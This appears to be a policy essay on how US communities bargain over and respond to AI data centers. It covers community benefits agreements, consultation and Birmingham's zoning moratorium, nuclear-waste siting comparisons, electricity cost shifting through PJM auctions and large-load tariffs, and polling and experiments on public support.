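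Jacob Hochard and Caden Bogus, resource economists in Wyoming, are more optimistic. In *How Communities Are Bargaining With Big Tech Over Data Centers*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, they argue that agreements last when residents can point to specific things they won, and when one deal covers money, power, water, noise and reporting, because residents care about different things. Barber County, Kansas, for example, asked Google about school and park improvements, daycare and internships. Hochard and Bogus illustrate their argument with cases but don't measure whether opinion improved in any of them.

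### Whether a town can enforce the promises

A promise of payment is worth more if the town can collect without suing. Lancaster's agreement is strong in this respect because a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay if the developer doesn't, can cover the full $20 million. The city can also ask a court to stop operations if the owners break other promises and don't fix the problem within 30 to 60 days. Anyone who buys a campus has to take on its obligations.

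The limits on the buildings are looser. The owners must run on 100% clean electricity, but under the draft they can meet that requirement by buying renewable energy certificates from anywhere in the United States, which need not change the power that reaches Lancaster. Each campus must be no louder at nearby homes than the neighborhood was before construction. Columbia Law School criticizes the agreement for not setting a limit in decibels, though the draft gives a method for measuring the old noise level, based on the quietest hour. A bigger weakness is that the limit seems to apply to each campus separately, so the two together could be louder than the limit. Once a campus is finished and tested, the city can demand another noise check only in response to a reasonable complaint, and at most once every two years.

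Other agreements are weaker. The one in Pima County, Arizona, lists payments that are left to the developer's discretion. In Marysville, Ohio, a developer can transfer its obligations to a company that buys its assets and give notice that it is no longer liable. In DeKalb, Illinois, the company can review public records requests and black out information before the city answers, which makes it hard for residents to check whether the company has kept its promises. In St. Louis, the developer must make "reasonable efforts" to get half of its electricity from renewable sources within five years, and if it fails, it only has to "endeavor" to buy credits.

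The Federation of American Scientists concludes that none of the agreements has binding job requirements, but its own summaries describe some penalties. El Paso, Texas, can cut a developer's tax grants if it employs fewer than 50 people, and in Warrenton a shortfall in jobs triggers extra payments. The agreements do not require developers to hire local residents. Lancaster's owners have promised only "good faith efforts" to do so.

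Small governments may also lack the lawyers to hold a large company to its word. Devashree Saha of the World Resources Institute told Hoplamazian (2026), in *Want an animal shelter?*, that communities and developers rarely bargain as equals, and that a bankruptcy or sale could leave a town without money it had counted on. The AI Now Institute's *Considerations for Community Benefits Agreements* argues that such contracts "pale in comparison to legislation," since each covers only one project. Officials who had negotiated agreements told the Federation of American Scientists much the same: a contract can add to a zoning ordinance but can't make up for a bad one. (The next section covers who negotiates these agreements and when.)

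### Gifts, bribes and the vote in Cassville

Daniel Metzger, a lawyer at Columbia's Sabin Center for Climate Change Law, told Hoplamazian that anti-bribery laws make it hard for a local government to accept money explicitly in return for approving a project. Officials can more safely make a binding deal about the harms a project may cause, such as its water use or its demands on the fire department. Other benefits often come as informal donations, which a town may not be able to enforce and which look the most like bribes.

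A township next to Saline voted to block the OpenAI campus. The developer sued, and the township settled in return for a few million dollars for emergency services and farmland. Saline's mayor, Brian Marl, later showed the companies around the city's aging recreation center. On the Friday before the groundbreaking, they called to offer $10 million for improvements to it, enough for a waterfall and a lazy river. Marl thinks the gift changed few minds, and residents are still asking him to stop the project. That is not surprising, because the offer came too late to be part of a bargain.

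In Osage County, Oklahoma, a volunteer fire department turned down $250,000 from Google, more than the department's annual budget, because of community concerns. In Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, the developer NorthPoint offered $10,000 to every household if it could build a data center for Amazon. Some residents called the offer a bribe. It came to about $4,000 a person for a household of average size, slightly more than the largest figure in the table but less than half the median price in the survey.

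People can still welcome the money when they see what it does for them. In Ellendale, North Dakota, a town of 1,100, Mayor Don Flaherty negotiated no formal agreement, but the town's tax base has more than tripled and residents pay less for electricity. He says the benefits outweigh his worries. Rents have doubled for some families, though, and there is a constant hum at the edge of town. His view is one official's opinion, and the families who moved away because of the rent may disagree.

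Promised jobs and tax revenue did not win over residents at a town meeting in Cassville, Wisconsin. In April 2026, they voted 44 to 0 for a ban on data centers of up to two years, Wisconsin Watch (2026) reported. A data center would have brought a promised 50 jobs and more than $5.5 million a year in property tax. It would also have taken about 500 acres of the Driftless area, a region of steep bluffs and farmland along the Mississippi. Residents feared for their wells, their electric bills and the value of their homes.

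But nobody in the garage had an offer to accept. The developer was anonymous, its site was secret, and no contract guaranteed the estimated jobs and taxes. The 44 people who voted unanimously had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, so their vote can't show what the rest of the town would have accepted. Ron Brisbois, the county's economic development director, had met the developer but would not name it. He wondered whether residents would even notice if a battery factory moved in and used more water and power, and he suspected that they were reacting to the reputation of data centers. He may have been right, but a battery factory would have had to give its name.

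## What consultation changes

The people who voted in Cassville didn't know who the developer was or exactly where it wanted to build, and offering them more money would not have changed that. A developer or a council can also change how early residents learn about a project and how much say they get. Those changes should matter a good deal if opponents mainly object to how officials make decisions, and much less if they object to the noise or to AI.

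### Four degrees of participation

Officials use the word "consultation" for very different practices. Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on citizen participation for the federal government, ranked them in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), from manipulating residents at the bottom to letting them run a program at the top. Her ladder had eight rungs, but four levels are enough to describe consultation on data centers.

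Informing residents means telling them what is going to happen, as CRG's website did in Festus. A hearing lets them respond, but officials don't have to act on what they say. In a negotiation, residents or their representatives bargain over the terms, as Lancaster's officials did over the $20 million. If residents have the power to refuse, they can stop the project.

Who holds that power also matters. In a rezoning, the elected board holds it, and residents do only if they can force a public vote, which Festus said its code did not provide for. If the zoning already permits data centers, nobody in the town holds it.

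Arnstein complained that officials offered people a hearing as if it were power. Many people seem to know the difference. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), a study of an AI tool for public comment, includes a survey of about 70 people. Most knew that residents can speak at council meetings, but only 28% agreed that their voice is heard in local decisions, and 43% disagreed. The sample is too small to represent the country.

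### Decide, announce, defend

Siting researchers call the usual approach "decide, announce, defend," which Michael O'Hare, Lawrence Bacow and Debra Sanderson described in *Facility Siting and Public Opposition* (1983). A developer chooses the site and design in private, announces a finished plan, and then defends it against objections. This is quick at first because few people are there to argue. But by the time of the announcement, the company has paid for land options, engineering and a grid study, so every change costs money and its staff have reason to treat a question about the location as an attack.

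*A Question of Fit* (Kassir, 2026), a paper from Caltech's center for science, society and policy, describes a self-reinforcing cycle. Developers under pressure to build fast leave residents out because their questions take time. Residents then wonder what the company is hiding and are more suspicious of the next project, which gives the next developer a better reason to keep quiet.

The timing of a hearing also determines what it can be about. Miklian (2026) points out in *Data Center Constructions in the United States* that a council hearing objections before it grants permits is deciding whether to allow the project. Afterward, the council has to justify its approval, and the discussion may turn to the terms, which leaves people who oppose the project outright with no decision to influence. In Urbana, Ohio, the council changed its zoning in 2025 to allow data centers in a light manufacturing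 district, then faced months of packed meetings about a proposed data center. It unanimously reversed the change in 2026, according to Peak of Ohio's *Urbana City Council reverses data center zoning change*.

A late hearing doesn't necessarily make things worse. In the experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, students who spoke too late to change anything still thought the procedure fairer than students who never spoke. But in a 1979 experiment by Robert Folger and colleagues, having a say sometimes backfired. Students who had a say over how someone divided their pay, and got an unfair share anyway, generally took it better than students with no say. If they then learned that another student also thought the division was unfair, they took it worse. A crowded hearing comes close to those conditions, since a speaker learns that hundreds of her neighbors agree with her and then watches the board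 approve the project. No one has tested whether the effect carries over from small sums in a laboratory to a data center next door.

### What wind turbine neighbors say

The best survey evidence on process comes from the 1,705 Americans described earlier, who live within five miles of a wind turbine. In *Reconsidering Barriers to Wind Power Projects*, Jeremy Firestone, Ben Hoen and colleagues (2018) looked mainly at those who had known about their local project before construction. People who thought the developer had been open, and that the community could influence the outcome, viewed the turbines more favorably, even after accounting for their opinions of the turbines' sound and look. Perceived openness was also the best predictor of whether they called the planning process fair.

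But people who like an outcome tend to remember the process kindly. Suppose that 60 of 100 neighbors like their turbines and that the planning process had no effect on anyone's opinion. If 70% of the people who like the turbines call the process fair, and 20% of the others do, then 50 people call it fair, and 42 of those (84%) like the turbines. Of the 50 who call it unfair, only 18 (36%) do. The gap is 48 points even though the process changed nobody's mind. Accounting for views on sound and appearance doesn't remove the problem, because people who like the turbines may judge those more favorably too. The survey also covers only finished projects, so it leaves out the places where people were angry enough to stop one.

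Experiments randomly assign people to read about different processes, so liking the outcome can't explain differences in their reactions. In *A Turbine Is Not Only a Turbine*, Ulf Liebe, Anna Bartczak and Jürgen Meyerhoff (2017) asked Germans and Poles to judge descriptions of local wind projects whose details varied at random. Acceptance was higher when residents could take part in the planning and when a group of citizens owned the turbines. In *Public Responses to Community Compensation*, Bart Terwel, Namkje Koudenburg and Emma ter Mors (2014) found that people reacted better to a payment for the host community when the developer had consulted residents beforehand, possibly because an offer people helped to shape looks less like a bribe.

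These experiments describe projects to people who will never live next to them and who have no reason to doubt that the consultation took place. At real hearings, people often dispute whether it did.

Peter Esaiasson and colleagues give the strongest reason to doubt that consultation wins over many opponents in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019). In many experiments, some with written scenarios and some with real groups, they compared the effect of the procedure with the effect of getting the decision one wanted. A fair procedure increased acceptance, but the decision itself mattered far more. They concluded that democratic governments can gain little acceptance by changing their procedures. A town that consults well should therefore expect most committed opponents to remain opposed, though a few may be less bitter about losing.

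### Nuclear waste and the power to refuse

Countries looking for somewhere to bury nuclear waste have involved the public to widely varying degrees. Several began by choosing a site, announcing it and defending the decision, then gave communities the power to refuse after people protested.

| Country | Who could refuse | How they voted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | The host municipality, by law | Eurajoki's council, 20–7 in favor (2000) | The waste company built its repository there |
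| Sweden | The host municipality, by law, with a narrow exception | Storuman, 71% against (1995); Malå, 54% against (1997); Östhammar's council, 38–7 in favor (2020) | The company left Storuman and Malå; the government approved Östhammar in 2022 |
| Canada | The local municipality and First Nation, by the waste organization's own rule | Ignace, 77% in favor in a community poll; the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, in favor of going ahead with studies (2024) | The organization chose a site in their area in November 2024 |
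| United States | Nobody, since Congress could override the state | Nevada's governor vetoed Yucca Mountain (2002) | Congress overrode the veto; the government stopped work around 2010, after spending billions of dollars |

The table provides strong support for seeking consent. The three countries that allowed a refusal have sites, and the United States, which singled out Nevada by act of Congress in 1987, does not. But four countries are a small sample, and they differ in much else, including trust in government. Local willingness also helped determine which places reached a vote. Eurajoki and Östhammar already had nuclear power plants, so many residents worked in the industry or knew someone who did. Sweden's company turned to places with plants after losing votes in Storuman and Malå, which had none.

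The power to refuse therefore probably helped identify towns that were already willing more than it persuaded others. It may also have made some towns more willing to consider hosting. In Canada, 22 communities signed up to learn about hosting nuclear waste, which is easier to do if a town can drop out later. Sweden's nuclear waste company also agreed to pay for local development in both of its last two candidate municipalities, with about three quarters of the money going to the one it didn't choose, so the money was hard to mistake for payment in return for consent.

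Seeking consent also requires deciding whose consent counts. Nye County, which contains Yucca Mountain, was much friendlier to the repository than the rest of Nevada. In South Bruce, Ontario, the other Canadian finalist, only 51% voted in favor. Data centers raise the same problem on a smaller scale. A town that wants the taxes may outvote the households within earshot, and the next town over may share the aquifer but have no vote.

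Developers of AI data centers also have less time to consult than nuclear waste agencies do. A country needs one repository and can search for decades, as Finland did from the early 1980s until 2000. Developers choose sites largely by how soon they can get power, and a year of consultation may erase the advantage that made a site worth choosing. But they need many sites and have many candidates, so they can accept refusals more often than a nuclear waste agency can.

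### Birmingham's 180 days

Hundreds of local governments halted data center applications in 2026, and many said they would use the time to consult residents. Charlotte's halt ran for 150 days, and its staff offered residents several ways to give feedback. Cleveland halted applications for three months, with an option for three more, so that officials could "hear from residents and stakeholders" and write safeguards. Miklian treats Birmingham, Alabama, as in many ways a typical case, and what residents there asked for and what they got are well documented.

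On March 3 the council voted unanimously to stop taking applications for the largest data centers for 180 days. City leaders stressed that this was not a ban, Javacia Harris Bowser reported in The Birmingham Times. They could extend the halt by 90 days, according to Govly's *Council Highlights* (2026). The halt didn't cover the AI cloud company Nebius's planned data center in the Oxmoor Valley neighborhood, because the city had already begun processing it.

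City staff then drafted rules, and the April version allowed the largest data centers outright in light manufacturing zones. In two other kinds of zone, each project would need a "special exception", which requires the zoning board to hold a public hearing where residents can question the developer. At a hearing on April 28, some residents and environmental advocates said the draft encouraged data centers, while business groups warned that restrictions could put off developers, according to NNPA's *Birmingham City Council delays vote until June on data center regulations*. The Alabama Rivers Alliance, an environmental group, says big businesses also asked the council to remove the special exception.

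The version that came back in June had no special exception. A developer can now build without a hearing if it meets 20 conditions, including closed-loop cooling, noise studies, and a distance of 500 feet from residential areas. About 300 people came to the council meeting on June 9. Roughly 60 spoke, and none of those speakers supported the rules without changes, according to WBHM's *Crowds throng Birmingham City Hall as council passes data center rules* (2026). They wanted the special exception back, a distance of 1,000 feet, and a limit on noise rather than only a study. The council passed the rules that day by 6 to 3.

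Blevins (2026), in *Birmingham adopts strict new data center regulations after hours of public debate*, reports that Hunter Garrison, a city official, defended dropping the extra hearing by arguing that refusing a project that had met every requirement could look arbitrary in court. Lauren Gibson, a resident who spoke, argued that the special exception gives ordinary people notice of a project and the right to appear, present evidence and ask questions. David Butler, who lives in Oxmoor Valley, said that under the new rules "the next hyperscaler simply files a permit." Both sides have a point. Strict rules protect people who never hear about a project in time to object, while a hearing helps only those who turn up, but residents had asked for both.

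Some councilors said they had to act at once, because Nebius could otherwise expand its site without following the new rules. A lawyer for the Southern Environmental Law Center told WBHM that the council could have changed the moratorium to prevent that. The city had used 98 of the moratorium's 180 days and could still have extended it by 90.

On the scale set out above, Birmingham held hearings but did not negotiate with residents. Between April and June the city added a requirement to notify property owners within 500 feet of a project by letter, but it granted none of the speakers' three main requests. Some residents had praised the draft in April, but no speaker at the June hearing would accept it as it stood. This fits the frustration effect in Folger's experiments, although different people may have come to the two hearings, and nobody surveyed the city before and after. The advocates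 did not think the effort was wasted. In its *Statement Regarding Birmingham’s Data Center Ordinance*, the Alabama Rivers Alliance welcomed the water rules but regretted the loss of a formal process for the public.

The case also shows a drawback of consulting early. The city gave its first public notice of new rules on December 16, 2025, eleven weeks before the halt began. In a lawsuit, neighbors allege that Nebius's developers used the delay to get ahead of the rules, with help from officials, according to BirminghamWatch's *New legal filing suggests Birmingham helped developers evade data center moratorium* (2026). The city says it can't intervene because the approval was already under way. In July a judge let two homeowners go ahead with a suit to stop construction, WBHM (2026) reported. A town that wants to consult the public on new rules would do better to halt applications on the day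 it announces the plan, if state law allows it.

### Early disclosure and the Caltech guidance

Other reformers want developers to disclose more and sooner. Mike Jones, a Virginia state senator, plans a 2027 bill against non-disclosure agreements for data centers and another to require hearings and disclosure, according to The Commonwealth Times' *VCU POLL* (2026). In a Virginia poll reported by the Augusta Free Press, 88% of voters said local governments should not keep details of these projects secret, and 65% would oppose a large data center in their community. So many people think they are owed openness whether or not they end up in favor.

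The evidence that secrecy causes projects to fail is mostly descriptive. In *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers*, written for the consultancy Carbon Direct, Gutierrez (2026) examined 46 projects that local opposition stopped or stalled. In the seven he studied closely, the most consistent complaint was about hidden buyers, non-disclosure agreements and private talks. Developers typically offered benefits only once their projects were in trouble, and the offers didn't save them. But Gutierrez looked only at projects that were stopped or stalled, and Heatmap's researchers found that the same complaint is common where projects go ahead.

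Kassir's paper has the most developed advice for towns. It grew out of a June workshop at Caltech, where researchers met elected officials, planners, and people from utilities and water agencies. She argues that a town should first decide what it is already trying to achieve and what it is afraid of losing, and then see whether a data center fits, rather than start by asking what it wants from one. For example, a town with an idle factory site may want jobs there, and a data center would be a poor way to get them.

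Much of her advice is about timing. If the zoning code allows data centers in industrial areas without a vote, the town may have little power to add conditions once an application arrives, so it should change the code beforehand and keep the right to judge large projects one by one. Birmingham changed its code beforehand but gave up much of that right. The town should also ask for detailed figures while it can still act on them, since its bargaining power drops sharply once the developer has its approvals and the utility has agreed to supply the site.

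One reason Kassir gives for consulting residents is that they know things a consultant can't easily find out, such as what burdens the town already carries and which tradeoffs people would accept. Talking to them before the design is final can therefore make the project better, even if it doesn't make it more popular. This is sensible and may be right, but she offers it as guidance and doesn't test it.

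As of December 2026, no published study has measured whether consulting residents raises support for a data center. The National Security Institute has run randomized experiments on which investments the public wants from developers and on how people compare data centers with other facilities, but it has not reported one on consultation. Heering and Voeten's *How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support* reports survey experiments in Germany on the three factors in its title.

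The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could describe the same data center to everyone and vary whether the town informed its residents, heard them, negotiated with them or let them vote. They should also vary whether the town approved the project, and ask people both whether they like the decision and whether they would accept it. With four processes, two outcomes and 400 people in each group, the experiment would need 3,200 people, about as many as the institute interviewed in June.

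### People who want no data center on any terms

Some opponents will not change their minds however well a town consults them. When Third Way asked about data centers that would use no water and add nothing to anyone's electric bill, 41% still opposed building them in their state, according to Sagatelova and Becker. In the August poll by Public First and ITIF, 49% said they would rather leave nearby land undeveloped than have a data center on it, even if the land had no other viable use, Route Fifty reported.

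Miklian distinguishes residents who want to keep a data center out from those who want time to examine it and those who want better terms. They attend the same meetings and are easily confused. A pause satisfies only the people who want time, and a community benefits agreement only those who want better terms. A council that treats them all as one group may offer a fund to people who wanted an answer about their wells, or a delay to people who had already decided to oppose the project. Asking residents early and separately what they want would at least show how many are in each group.

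If most people want no data center at all, a developer is better off learning that before it buys land options and pays for a grid study. An early refusal also spares the town a year of meetings and perhaps a lawsuit. By this measure, consultation that ends in a refusal has worked, though a developer that hired someone to engage the community may disagree.

If the council approves the project anyway, it can still help opponents by explaining its reasons, which people on the losing side seem to want. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), a study in which participants gave interviews and voted on one another's proposals, one person asked for just "a sentence or two about why it didn't pass." The council can also act on opponents' practical suggestions. Sheree Bishop, a speaker in Birmingham, asked the city to require measurements of noise, air, soil and water before construction, because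 without them nobody could prove later what the data center had changed. Those measurements would be as useful to people who opposed the data center as to anyone else.

### A developer that will not accept a refusal

Some local governments can't refuse a data center. After the township next to Saline voted against the OpenAI campus, the developer sued, and the township settled. In Birmingham, Garrison told the council that a city has to allow any legal land use somewhere within its limits, so it could not ban data centers, only put "guardrails" on them.

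Consultation in such a place can still settle matters such as where the building goes, how loud it may be, who checks, and what happens when the owner breaks a promise. These terms are worth having, and may matter most to a neighbor 300 yards away. But officials should say at the start that only the terms are open. If they ask people whether they want a data center and the answer has no effect, those people have good reason to stay home next time or to assume that the next invitation is also for show. The Festus speaker who told the council that it was finishing a process rather than starting one already assumed this.

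A developer can also promise to accept a community's decision. Ontario Power Generation, which wanted to bury its less radioactive waste near Lake Huron, promised in 2013 not to build without the support of the Saugeen Ojibway Nation, whose territory includes the site. In January 2020 the nation's members voted 1,058 to 170 against the project, and the company abandoned it after many years of work. Four years later the neighboring municipality of South Bruce could vote on a different repository knowing that a developer in the region had once accepted a no.

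Data center companies could object to copying this because most Americans oppose a data center near their homes, so a company that promised to leave whenever residents said no might have to leave nearly everywhere. The promise makes sense only if some places would say yes, and national polls can't show how many would. The mayor of Ellendale thinks the benefits outweigh his worries, and other small towns with a shrinking tax base may agree with him. A company could find them by publishing its requirements and inviting towns to apply. Sweden's waste company did this in 1992, but the two towns that got furthest in that first round, Storuman and Malå, both voted no.

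## What absorbing the costs changes

A town that can't refuse a data center can still try to keep the project's burdens from falling on other people. Cost absorption means that the developer pays for those burdens or prevents them, so that neighbors and other electricity customers end up no worse off. It is harder to call a bribe than a rebate or a community fund, because it gives people nothing extra. It should win over many opponents if they are responding to local burdens, but few if they object to AI or to the companies behind it.

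### How a data center raises other people's bills

Other customers can pay for a data center through the cost of new equipment and the price of power. When a utility builds a substation, it recovers the cost, plus interest and a profit for its shareholders, through rates that a state commission approves. The commission divides the utility's costs among households, businesses and industry, often according to how much power each group uses at peak times. Unless a rule assigns the substation's cost to the data center that needed it, the commission divides that cost the same way.

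Suppose a data center needs $500 million of new lines and substations, which the utility recovers at $50 million a year for 30 years. If utility regulators assign 40% of each year's charge to 400,000 households, they pay $20 million a year, or $50 each. Businesses, including the data center, pay the rest. The data center also helps pay for the existing grid, which can offset some or all of the $50. This helps explain why data centers slightly lowered average rates in the decade to 2024.

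A data center that pays for every wire it needs can still raise households' electricity bills. Its extra demand makes the grid operator call on more expensive plants, and the most expensive one sets the wholesale price for all of them, as in PJM's capacity auctions. If that adds half a cent per kilowatt-hour, a household that uses 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year pays about $52 more.

The charge for keeping enough power plants available can rise even faster. Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026) report in *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, written for New Jersey's utility regulator, that the price in PJM's auctions rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year beginning in June 2024 to $269.92 for the next. For a household that draws 2.5 kilowatts at the peak, that increase comes to about $220 a year, or $18 a month. In July 2026 the auction price was $325, the most a temporary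 cap allowed.

PJM (2026) points out that the $16.4 billion total from the July auction overstates the cost to customers, because some utilities own power plants or have bought capacity under private contracts. New Jersey's utilities rely on the market, so its residents pay the full auction price, and their average bills rose 17% to 20% in 2025. The same new data center can therefore cost a household in one state much more than a similar household in another.

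### What a large-load tariff changes

A tariff is a utility's published list of prices and conditions. A large-load tariff sets separate terms for very big customers, who typically sign long contracts, put up collateral and pay a minimum each month whether or not they use the power. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle compared 55 of these tariffs and similar arrangements, according to the American Public Power Association. The median minimum contract length was 12 years in tariffs proposed since 2025, up from five years in earlier ones. The minimum size for these terms ranged from 0.3 to 150 megawatts, so a data center that counts as a large load in one place may pay ordinary business rates in another.

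The table applies such a tariff to the $500 million example, under the assumptions that the tariff assigns the whole $50 million a year to the data center and that the commission would charge households 40% of any unpaid amount.

| What happens | Data center pays toward the upgrades | Each household pays |
|---|---|---|
| No large-load tariff | A share of the businesses' 60% | $50 a year |
| Tariff, and the data center runs as planned | $50 million a year | Nothing |
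| Tariff with an 80% minimum, and the data center uses hardly any power | $40 million a year | $10 a year |
| Data center closes when a 12-year contract ends | Nothing from year 13 | $50 a year for 18 years |
| Data center closes when a 5-year contract ends | Nothing from year 6 | $50 a year for 25 years |

The 80% minimum and the five-year contract come from a model tariff that Pennsylvania's regulatory staff proposed, according to *Emerging Trends in Data Center Tariffs and Rate Design Across the U.S* (2026). The tariff would cover customers of at least 50 megawatts, or 100 megawatts across several sites, and charge them for leaving early. The length of the contract can matter more than the minimum. In the example, a household would lose $10 a year from an underused data center but $1,250 in total from one that left after five years, unless another customer took over the lines.

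Dominion Energy, Virginia's largest utility, has a new tariff for customers of this kind. The consulting firm E3 (2026) estimated that the tariff cuts the net cost of building for a data center that never arrives by about 86%, compared with the old terms. About a seventh of the cost remains, even though the study was connected with CloudHQ, a data center developer with an interest in a low estimate.

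These contracts do much less to protect other customers from higher wholesale prices. Suppose existing customers buy 100 units of power at $1 each, and a data center that needs 10 units pushes the price up to $1.50. The data center pays $15, the full market price for its power, and the existing customers together pay $50 more. The company can truthfully say that it covers its own costs, even though it has added more than three times what it paid to other customers' bills.

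Joseph Bowring, who heads the firm that monitors PJM's markets, attributed $6.3 billion of the July auction's cost to data centers and said they were not paying it themselves, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Create About US$6.3 Billion in Electric Costs for PJM Customers*. He wants data centers to contract for their own power plants. For those that can't, he told Utility Dive, PJM would hold a separate auction and buy capacity under 15-year contracts. The rest of the region would then pay a price based on its own demand.

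A separate auction would protect other customers from higher prices, but it can't get power plants built quickly. Lahvis and colleagues report that PJM's last two main auctions fell 5.6% short of the reserves it wanted, despite record prices, because developers face slow permits, scarce equipment and uncertainty about future demand.

### What companies and governments have promised

President Trump responded to rising electricity bills with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge of March 4, 2026, which Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, 2026). Under the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), the companies agree to build, bring or buy enough new power for their data centers and to pay for all the grid upgrades they require. They also agree to pay for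 the power and equipment that utilities provide for them, whether or not they use the electricity. The other two commitments are to hire and train local people and to help the grid in emergencies.

If the companies kept the whole pledge, it would go further than most tariffs, because new power plants would also limit the effect on wholesale prices. In the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), Trump announced that the companies "guarantee" that their energy needs will not raise household electricity costs. But the pledge is nonbinding, according to the law firm McDermott's briefing *White House's "BYOG" policy creates opportunities*. It has no deadline, auditor or penalty, and it leaves each company to negotiate its rates "voluntarily" with utilities and states. Colman, Miller and Long (2026) reported in *Trump and AI leaders tout his 'build your own power plant'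 pledge* that energy market experts doubted from the start that it would shield ordinary customers. Bowring says the companies can't meet it in PJM's region under the current rules.

The pledge also covers only seven companies. CRG in Festus, QTS in Cedar Rapids and Chirisa in Lancaster are not among them, although a signatory that rents space in one of their buildings could accept the same obligations.

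States can go further because they regulate what utilities charge. A company that breaks a regulator's tariff owes money, whereas the pledge relies on the threat of bad publicity. In 2025, Oregon became one of the first states to require separate electricity prices for data centers, Axios reported. Florida's law, which took effect on July 1, 2026, directs the state's utility regulator to develop and enforce rates that protect other customers from the risks of very large users, according to Guffey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), who work for the regulator. Duke Energy's Florida utility withdrew a proposed tariff while the law was pending and filed a new one to comply.

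Federal regulators oversee the high-voltage lines that cross state borders. In October they approved new terms for large users of Duke's lines in the Carolinas, over objections that costs could still shift to other customers. Commissioner David Rosner called the terms "meaningful, if imperfect" and said consumer protections were "inadequate across the country" (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves Duke large load transmission rules despite cost-shift concerns*).

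Microsoft has separately promised to stop accepting local tax breaks, pay for energy upgrades and use less water. Anthropic, which did not sign the pledge, has committed to covering the cost of grid upgrades and bringing new power online. Tran finds it unclear how either company will extend these commitments to all its new sites. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon also plan to be "water positive" by 2030, meaning they will return more fresh water than they consume. But they needn't return it to the same place, so a company could meet that goal by restoring a wetland in one state while drawing down an aquifer in another.

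### Protections that move the burden

On-site power is the clearest example of how solving one problem can create another. A data center with its own gas turbines needs less from the grid, which spares customers across the region some cost, but Clark, Halsey and Alvarez note in *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans* (2026) that the turbines tend to worsen the air nearby. Neighbors, like everyone else in the region, would save a little on their bills, but only they would have to breathe the dirtier air.

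Global Strategy Group's April poll for Climate Power found that voters who opposed a local data center outnumbered supporters by 9 points, and by 18 points if it came with new diesel or gas generators next to the building. A company that kept its promise to ratepayers by building its own generators could therefore face more opposition.

The federal pledge contains a similar, smaller trade-off. The companies agree to make their backup generators available, where possible, when the grid runs short of power. That could prevent a blackout, but neighbors would breathe more diesel exhaust on days when the grid is strained.

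Closed-loop cooling saves water but uses more electricity. If it added 10% to the power use of a 100-megawatt data center, the increase would equal the demand of about 8,000 households. That tradeoff makes sense in a dry county with plenty of power, but a rule that requires closed loops everywhere will sometimes make matters worse, as in a wet county with an overloaded grid.

The pledge has no terms on noise, so that is left to local ordinances and contracts like Lancaster's. A developer can enclose the fans, buy quieter ones or build farther from houses. Building farther away takes much more land. A square building 1,000 feet on each side covers 23 acres. A 500-foot buffer on every side brings the site to 92 acres, and the 1,000-foot buffer that residents of Birmingham asked for brings it to 207. The buffer can stay as woods or fields, but someone has to prevent houses from being built there.

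### Whether cost protection wins support

Requiring data centers to cover their own costs is very popular. In Global Strategy Group's poll, 76% of voters wanted to require data centers to pay the full cost of the energy and grid equipment they need, and 73% wanted stronger protection from air, water and noise pollution. Route Fifty reported that requiring data centers to pay their full electricity costs also had overwhelming support in the August survey by Public First and ITIF, a think tank that favors building data centers.

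But those answers don't show that cost protection would make people accept a data center. In the same survey, support for a permanent statewide ban exceeded opposition by 20 points. Someone who wants no data centers can still want any that get built to cover their own costs.

Asking about a data center with and without a protection is more informative. In Global Strategy Group's poll, people opposed a local data center by 9 points but supported it by 31 points if it ran on clean energy instead of fossil fuels. In rural counties where a data center had already caused a dispute, a majority supported one that ran on clean energy. But the poll's sponsor campaigns for clean energy, and contrasting it with fossil fuels encourages people to say which they prefer. The share who expected a local data center to help or not affect their utility bills also rose from 35% to 53% when it ran on clean energy,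 although a solar farm doesn't by itself keep anyone's bill down. So some of the 40-point swing probably reflects how people feel about wind and solar rather than their judgment about costs.

The Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026) reports a similar effect for the federal pledge. In May the policy group, which argues for building data centers with binding commitments, surveyed 1,010 registered voters and found 56% in favor of the pledge and 14% opposed. Voters who said knowing about the pledge made them more supportive of data centers outnumbered those who said it made them less supportive by 22 points. The margin was 31 points after voters learned that many modern data centers reuse their cooling water for years.

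The effect is likely to be smaller in practice for three reasons. The question described the pledge as "requiring" companies to build their own power plants, which it doesn't. The results also count anyone who felt "somewhat more supportive," including people who still opposed data centers. And respondents didn't hear an opponent's reply, which they would at a hearing. In one of its best-performing arguments, the group told voters it was "the truth" that new data centers bring their own power instead of drawing from the grid, which is false for the many that connect to it.

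In Third Way's survey, 41% opposed even data centers with no effect on water or bills, which is still the most direct evidence of a limit to how much absorbing the costs can reduce opposition. This share is larger than local-cost explanations would suggest, though the question left out noise, land and air pollution. The result also fits the Harvard/MIT survey, in which expected quality of life mattered more than expected prices.

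### The German experiment

Heering and Voeten used a vignette and conjoint experiment in Germany to test how much costs matter compared with a data center's other features. In a vignette experiment, researchers give randomly chosen groups slightly different texts and compare their answers. In a conjoint experiment, people judge invented projects whose features, such as the operator, the energy source and the effect on electricity prices, vary at random. Since any operator can appear with any price, a difference in average support between German and American operators can't arise because one is usually shown with higher prices.

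The method also measures the effect of every feature on the same scale. In an invented example, average support is 60% for projects with a German operator and 40% for those with an American one, and it is 55% without a price increase and 45% with a large one. The operator's nationality then changes support by 20 points and the price increase by 10, so an American company that prevented the whole price increase would recover only half of the support it lost because of its nationality.

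Heering and Voeten found that people strongly favored German or European operators over American or Chinese ones. The operator's origin had a large effect even compared with substantial price increases or a change in energy source. Climate goals and local environmental and economic effects mattered too. Despite people's strong preferences about operators, prompting them to think about digital sovereignty, the idea that a country should control its own data and computing, raised support for building more data centers only slightly.

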